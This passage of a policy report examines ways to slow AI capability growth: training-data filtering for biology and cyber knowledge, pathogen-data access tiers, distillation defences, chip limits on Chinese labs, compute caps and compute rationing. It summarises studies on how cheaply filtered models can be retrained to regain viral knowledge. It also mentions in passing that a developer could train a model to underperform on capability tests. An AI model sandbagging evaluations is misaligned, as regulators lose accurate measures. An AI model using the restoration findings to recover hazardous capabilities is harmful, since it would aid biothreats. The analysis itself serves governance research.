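| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Medical words and phrases | About chance level on two medical exams | Slightly weaker in biology, no loss in other subjects |

Chen's team describe their result as a one-third cut because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. A model that scores only 8.7 points above guessing doesn't know much, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models, which know far more. The other two results are stronger, but all three studies tested knowledge, mostly with exam questions, and none tested whether a filtered model would be less help to someone trying to build a weapon.

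Rathi and Radford also express the effect in compute, which allows a comparison with limits on chips. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. A tenfold cut in chips would therefore have set back the model's medical knowledge less than either filter did, and would have set back its other capabilities as well. The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough. If every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so the estimate seems to extrapolate to less compute than any of their models used.

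Filtering has a greater effect on larger models, at least at the sizes tested so far. An unfiltered model learns more about the sensitive subject as it grows, while a filtered one has little to learn from. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, Maiwald's team for viral proteins, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) for text models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The trend could reverse in still larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, and even the best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time.

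Some users, such as vaccine researchers, have good reasons to want the missing knowledge. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would double the cost. Roland and colleagues propose adding a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, the procedure always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the rest of the network only about half the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of what the model learned about virology. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, this method worked about as well as filtering. The developer could then give the complete model to vetted customers and the reduced one to everyone else.

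### Teaching the knowledge back

Filtering training data matters most for open models. Companies that keep their weights private can also block dangerous requests while people use the model, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can switch off such checks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, since a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user with the weights and the right data can still train the model to acquire it.

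O'Brien's team tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it and usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

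The protection costs little to undo, though. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. Retraining the largest of their own protein models on the missing viral proteins cost $47 to $79 and brought it back to the level of its unfiltered counterpart. The cost rose steeply with model size, from about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters.

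Restoring a removed capability to a frontier model would probably cost more. O'Brien's retraining data was about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the most expensive protein case took about 0.4% of the original compute. The same shares of a run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $1 million and $7 million at Maiwald's prices. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a government or a well-funded group could. The shares may change with model size, however. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed proportionally less retraining, whereas Maiwald's team found that larger protein models needed more.

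Getting the data may be the harder part for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that their retraining dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless material. Collecting dangerous text would take rarer expertise, and the people who have it may not want to help. Filtering should therefore last longest when an attacker can't download what the developer left out.

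### Small models with the right data

Compute limits are also weakest for specialised models. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley, argues against thresholds for model size or training compute because small models with the right data match or beat large ones. Its main example is a test in which a model has to outline the object in a picture that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

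This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in design and PaliGemma is meant for many tasks. They also report that image classifiers became more accurate within a year while requiring 42% less computation, but that reduction is for processing a single image, not for training, which weakens the example. Their conclusion still seems right for narrow tasks. It is less convincing for broad abilities such as planning a long project, where the most capable models have also been among the largest.

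The protein models are a better example than the pictures. Training the largest took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula, far below even the lower threshold that the United States once set for biological models. The 757 H100s that the November rule allows without a licence could complete that training in about five hours at 40% of full speed. No plausible limit on chips would prevent this, so a government that wants to keep such a model from learning about viruses has to act on the data.

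Some developers of biological models already leave out viral data voluntarily. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion worked by retraining Evo 2 on some human viruses and holding others back. Within an hour of H100 time, the model could predict the DNA of a held-back species as well as it predicted familiar, harmless DNA, provided that the retraining data included close relatives. It did much worse when a whole genus, the next larger group, was held back. Predictions for one viral family improved by about a fifth after 1,000 training steps, while those for another barely improved after 2,000.

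Wei's team also found signs of relevant knowledge without retraining the model. They fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity, using 5,600 laboratory measurements of mutations in human viruses. The formula's predictions for other mutations correlated with the measured effects at 0.159, about the same as those of an unfiltered protein model. The filter apparently hid this ability more than it removed it. A correlation of 0.159 is weak, though, and the researchers say the model's present abilities are too limited to be readily useful to an attacker.

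### Graded access to pathogen data

If attackers can use public data to restore the capabilities that filtering removed from a model, governments could try to keep the most dangerous data from becoming public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five biosecurity levels by how much it would probably help an AI model learn dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each level.

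| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
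| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced dangerous traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs there and take out only results that someone had checked. Researchers already use hospitals' health records this way, though not to train large AI models. The system would also have to stop users from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since those weights could carry the dangerous ability.

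In the American version of the plan, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, and they want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They cite complaints about existing controls on human genetic data, where committees can take months to answer a request.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so controls can apply before copies circulate. Producing this data takes equipment and trained staff. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a report from the US National Academies which found that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. A government could plausibly control the supply of new data, since a few laboratories and funders produce much of the specialised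 data.

Level 1 would achieve the least, because so many viral sequences are already public. Wei's team used a single open database to collect more than ten million distinct sequences from human infections. Restrictions on new laboratory measurements could do more, but only if models need those measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they do, because the effects of a virus are hard to predict from its genes alone. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce, and say the levels would need revising if models generalise that well.

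The retraining experiments give the proposal some support. When Maiwald's team removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that they couldn't learn much about one family from the others. Evo 2's difficulty with an unfamiliar genus also supports the proposal. But the model succeeded with unfamiliar species, so controls have to cover whole groups of related viruses. Withholding data on one notorious species would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public.

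Controls could also slow research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the early months of the pandemic, when scientists everywhere were working from shared data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception seems sensible, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak quickly, and the data they released would stay public afterwards.

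### Where filtering stops working

This approach depends on developers choosing to filter or obeying a rule that requires it, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have with current methods for inspecting datasets. Many developers also filter for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal details and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future training runs. Jaspreet Pannu, one of the scientists behind the biosecurity levels, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which biological data is dangerous, so some make their best guess.

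Developers also have practical reasons to hesitate before filtering training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A developer may not find a mistake in the filter until training ends, and correcting it could mean starting again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite one study that found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They say such differences in results are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

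A filtered model can also use information it gets after training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about biological threats, with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models did badly without the abstract but well with it. A model that can search the web could find many such documents by itself. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with retraining. A company running a closed model can monitor what the model retrieves, but no developer can do that for copies on other people's computers.

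A model can learn some abilities from documents that a filter wouldn't recognise as dangerous. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches a skill. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, after its developers had selected for English. A model might likewise combine ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering into a capability its developer meant to prevent, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. Removing all the knowledge that contributes to such a capability would make the model useless to most scientists.

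Filtering training data seems to work better for blocking facts than attitudes. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it than models trained with it. O'Brien's team suggest that rudeness or a willingness to help criminals requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Facts about a pathogen, by contrast, appear in relatively few documents and are hard to infer from other text.

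Programming is an especially hard case because a model that can repair a security flaw can often work out how to exploit it. Roland's team removed a cybersecurity module, but they had trained it on about 40 million tokens of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer. A developer that removed computer code from its training data would lose one of its most valuable products. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks further weakens filtering, because the model may get better at finding flaws without reading anything about hacking. For abilities like this, controlling who can use the model or limiting training compute looks more promising than filtering text.

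The last problem is that an attacker can choose a different model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and no developer can recall weights already downloaded. If one capable open model has learned about dangerous pathogens, filtering by every other developer does little to keep that knowledge from an attacker. Other developers could also distil the missing knowledge from the unfiltered model into their own. A filtering rule for open models therefore needs to cover every country whose developers release models near the frontier, and to take effect before any of them releases a model with the ability governments want to block.

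## Chinese developers under limits on both inputs

Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments or from limits on one input at a time. In 2026, a few Chinese developers faced limits on both data and compute. American AI companies made it harder for them to train on American models' answers, and in November the US government restricted the chips they rent abroad. The effects are best documented at Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot, because people familiar with both companies described them to Reuters.

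### Two release schedules

Epoch AI lists the companies' releases up to April, and press reports supply the later ones.

| 2026 | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Kimi K2.5 |
| February | GLM-5 | |
| April | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
| June | GLM-5.2 | |
| July | | Kimi K3 |
| August | GLM-5.3 | |
| November | GLM-5.4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (available by late November) |

Over the summer both companies seemed to be catching up with their American rivals. GLM-5.2 came fourth in a ranking of models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Kimi K3 came third a month later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But by mid-September newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth,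 according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Z.ai's releases then slowed. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 each came eight to ten weeks after the previous model, but GLM-5.4 came at least twelve weeks after GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported the GLM-5.4 release on 23 November. Z.ai had planned to release a different model that month, a much larger flagship called GLM-5.5.

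Moonshot has so far released a new model every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would be due in January 2027.

### What Reuters' sources said

A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites two people who said that GLM-5.5 was late. One blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

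A person with knowledge of Moonshot said the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. In that case, K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. The person added that distillation defences had already slowed Moonshot's work.

The chip rule is unlikely to be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed November. It took effect only on the 19th, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February to get a licence, although some suppliers had started to withdraw earlier. Distillation defences are a better explanation, but Z.ai may also have had ordinary trouble with a bigger model. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2. If Z.ai kept the same number of training tokens per parameter and used the same share of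 parameters for each token, training would take about 16 times as much compute.

This evidence is too thin to estimate either limit's effect precisely. Most of the details each come from a single anonymous source, and a company that misses a deadline has some reason to blame outsiders. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which may not happen if the US government licenses some rentals.

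### Post-training first, pretraining later

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two limits affect different stages of development. Distillation mostly supplies examples for post-training, which developers repeat for each intermediate release. Losing access to a teacher model can therefore slow the next update within months. Losing rented chips does more harm to the large pretraining runs that produce a new flagship model.

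The amounts of compute support this distinction. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 40% of full speed, that would take more than seven months on the 757 H100s allowed without a licence, or about nine days on 8,000 B200s. Training on the distilled exchanges in the earlier example would take only 40 hours on the same 757 H100s, if the developer could still get those exchanges.

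Z.ai's releases don't fit the distinction as clearly. It released its intermediate model, but the flagship was late, partly because of distillation defences. That could happen if Z.ai had finished pretraining GLM-5.5 and lacked good examples for the next stage, but Reuters' source didn't say which stage was causing the delay. Compute limits can also slow post-training, because reinforcement learning needs many chips.

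### Whether Kimi K3 depended on distillation

Defences against distillation matter less if a developer can make progress without it. In July, Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. The same month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026).

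The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's cybersecurity results as support for the accusation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested each model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

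Distillation could produce this weakness, since a student model can't copy answers that the teacher model's safeguards block. But K3 may just have had less training in cybersecurity. Moonshot's denial could also be partly true, because a better architecture would help a model learn from any data, including another model's answers. If Reuters' source is right that the defences have slowed Moonshot, the company was relying on distillation to some extent by the autumn, whether or not it used distillation to train K3.

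### How the companies adapted

Moonshot replaced its source of data faster than its source of chips. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's, according to Reuters' source. It didn't have to build anything first, and those models were still more capable than its own. The source didn't say how much the switch cost. The main drawback may be lower-quality data, since both companies' models ranked below Anthropic's best in late November. Moonshot would also have to switch again if Google and Meta strengthened their defences.

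Moonshot's search for chips had produced much less by late November. Infobae, citing CNBC, reports that the company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. One source said the proposed terms required Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer, because data-centre operators and their lenders feared a future ban. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve users, though a third also knew of interest in using them for training. None of the sources said Moonshot had signed a deal.

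The November rule now covers Europe too. If the chips were B200s, a cluster of 8,000 would exceed the limit about 24 times over, so moving from Asia to Europe doesn't remove the need for a licence. Moonshot has also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It was short of compute even before the rule. In July it paused new subscriptions so it could serve existing subscribers, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*.

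Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, using a "Loop Transformer" design. Looped designs generally pass text through the same layers several times, which adds calculation without adding parameters. Z.ai says the result performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* notes that the company published no test scores to support this at launch.

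The new design seems to need a lot of compute to run. Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long. In one independent test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. Z.ai may have saved compute in training but then used much of it to serve users, which is a disadvantage for a company short of chips.

The Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the combination of the two limits a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. That overstates their effect, because Moonshot had already found new models to distil. The founder of an education company, quoted in the same article, expects little effect on firms that build applications, because few of them train their own models.

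### DeepSeek and Chinese chips

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described training on Chinese chips as one of the company's biggest strategic bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026).

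DeepSeek's models can already be post-trained on Huawei hardware. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a Huawei-led team did so with about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Pretraining on Huawei hardware is still only planned. DeepSeek intends to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

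DeepSeek tested its software for moving data between Ascend chips on a hand-tuned experimental system, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026). Such tests don't show how well the chips would perform in a full training run.

The Standard cites a Chinese media estimate that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 30,000 H100s or the same number of Ascend 950s. The Ascend figure looks too low, because an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. But even 60,000 Ascend 950s would be only 4% of the accelerators Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Keeping them working together for months may be harder than buying them, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can do this.

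However, domestic chips don't replace answers from another company's models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is also struggling with distillation defences. And if the November rule really can delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai still needs foreign compute despite working with Huawei.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure how far a Chinese model trails by the time since an American model first reached the same level. The estimate depends heavily on the tests. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas results on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested about two months. Hindustan Times describes a similar pattern in research by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight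 to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

Several other estimates cover the months before and after the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured cybersecurity skills in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, did so in November. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure based on dozens of tests.

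| Estimate | Models | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Chinese open models | General | 4 months |
| Barry, November | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
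| 80,000 Hours, autumn | Best Chinese models | General | 6.5 months |

The later figures are somewhat larger, but they can't reflect the November rule because GLM-5.3 came out in August and 80,000 Hours wrote its article before the rule existed. Distillation defences and faster American progress may both have contributed to the increase. The gap also grows whenever American companies release better models and Chinese companies don't, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release will show a smaller gap than one made three months later.

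Percentage scores make the trend even harder to read. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The October figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with an Anthropic model's 83.4 on a single set of tests. In late November, Artificial Analysis scored the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, a gap of 28%. It had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' relative scores, so the November scores aren't directly comparable even with its own summer results.

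Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach up to nine months but doesn't explain its estimate. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should provide better evidence, especially if independent testers can compare them with American models on questions that neither country's developers have seen.

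## Rules meant to slow capability growth

Export controls and distillation defences hold back particular companies. A government that wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities overall also has to restrain the leading developers, most of which are American. No law in force does this, but lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to do so, nearly all of which target compute.

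### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about their models and report dangerous incidents. If their revenue is over $500 million, they must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar aims, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

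None of these laws limits compute or data. A developer that meets the duties can train as large a model as it likes, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the duties to cost a small fraction of what the model does. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas a regulator often learns what a model can do only afterwards. A high threshold also spares small developers. Belfield describes how such laws could become stricter, with regulators first requiring a risk assessment before each large training run and later gaining the power to refuse permission. Companies that did not comply would lose access to advanced chips. The threshold would begin to slow developers only once regulators could refuse permission.

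Some capable models fall below existing thresholds. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold but below California's. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, is below both. The European Commission can still designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to find a reason.

Both laws count reinforcement learning as training, but it is harder to measure than pretraining. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, so the usual formula no longer works, and regulators have to decide whether discarded attempts count. Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model, so a developer that gets better results by letting a model reason for longer doesn't add to the model's training total. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute as the model's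 whole training run in about six weeks.

Efficiency gains gradually weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2027. Meanwhile, more companies will be able to afford runs above the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise thresholds so that they cover only a few frontier models, but this would exempt increasingly capable models. Lowering thresholds would bring in smaller developers. Either change would be slow under a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require government testing of models above 10²⁶ operations before release, and only Congress could approve a new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

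### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

A hard cap forbids training runs above a certain size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes such a cap in a draft treaty that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) a threat to human survival. They want to halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades.

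The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B used about five times the limit. The larger Comma model, trained on openly licensed text, would have needed approval. The largest protein model in the virus-filtering experiments used too little compute to need approval, so the agreement would do little about specialised biological models.

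The United States and China would lead the coalition. Their intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, then impose sanctions, and could eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

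At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a legal cluster outside monitoring could hardly break the ban by itself. But it could reach 10²² in 18 days, so the approval rule would be much harder for inspectors to enforce than the ban, unless developers chose to report their medium-sized runs.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the cap is C and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years:

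value of a run at the cap, in today's compute = C × gᵗ

cap needed to hold capability constant = C ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual gain. The table also includes a slow rate, taken from the small experiments on data quality, and a fast rate, which is Epoch AI's best guess when post-training is included. The table uses training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches GPT-5 | Time until it matches Grok 4 | Cap needed after five years |
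|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10 years | 15 years | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3.8 years | 5.7 years | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

A falling cap would offset these gains in theory, but inspectors would soon be unable to enforce it. If the gains were threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall with the cap, reaching a single H100 after two and a half years. If they were tenfold a year, then after five years the government would have to prevent a training run that one H100 could finish in seven hours.

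Officials would also have to know how fast efficiency was improving. If they lowered the cap threefold a year while efficiency rose tenfold, permitted models would still improve. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, the rule would ban models less capable than those it had allowed the year before. Officials could test models trained at the cap each year and adjust the cap, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

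For these reasons they would also have the agreement forbid research that advances general AI or undermines monitoring, and require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would slow some discoveries by itself, though it is uncertain how many.

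The proposal may already be late. Scher and colleagues say that a halt has to come before AI can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a year after the proposal was published the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. Under a cap on new training, developers could still use those models to look for efficiency gains.

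### Rationing research compute

The United States could also tell its own companies how to divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out several versions of this policy for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In the simplest, the government orders a temporary halt and makes companies use all their compute to serve customers.

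A longer-lasting version might require companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training new models. Third-party auditors working inside each company would check this split. To stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, the rule would require them to publish nearly all the code and results from the work they count as safety research.

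If the share of compute left for research is fixed, the amount of research compute grows as companies buy chips. If a company's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimated rate for the world's AI chips, 5% of it would equal 16.5% of today's stock after one year and over half after two. To keep research compute constant, the government would have to cut the research share to about 1.5% after the first year. Lifland and colleagues want officials to adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities are growing. A company might also disguise research as sales, for example by serving a customer that shares its results with the company, so auditors would need to know who the customers were.

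Another version restricts the use of AI in AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine, for this research. This slows the process by which each model helps to build the next, without directly limiting chips or data. Auditors would have to decide which of a company's AI conversations counted as research, and developers could contest those decisions. The group prefers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but it relies on subjective estimates that a careless or hostile government could distort.

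### Growth limits in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican. It would let CAISI, a US government body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The wording is broad enough to cover chips, data or both. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

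A limit on capability growth has an advantage over any limit on inputs, because a developer that replaced chips with better data would still have to obey it. But someone has to measure capability, and a developer could keep its strongest model out of testing or train it to do badly on the tests. The draft would make both harder by placing government evaluators inside companies. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

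Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs at the end of those 18 months would use about eleven times as much compute as at the beginning.

The two competing bills don't limit capability growth. The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw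 superintelligence permanently.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September, he and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary measures.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

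The postponement restricts Anthropic's compute for only one purpose, and the company enforces it on itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. The postponement alone probably does little to slow the field, because other companies have not stopped and Anthropic can use its chips for experiments during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous model.

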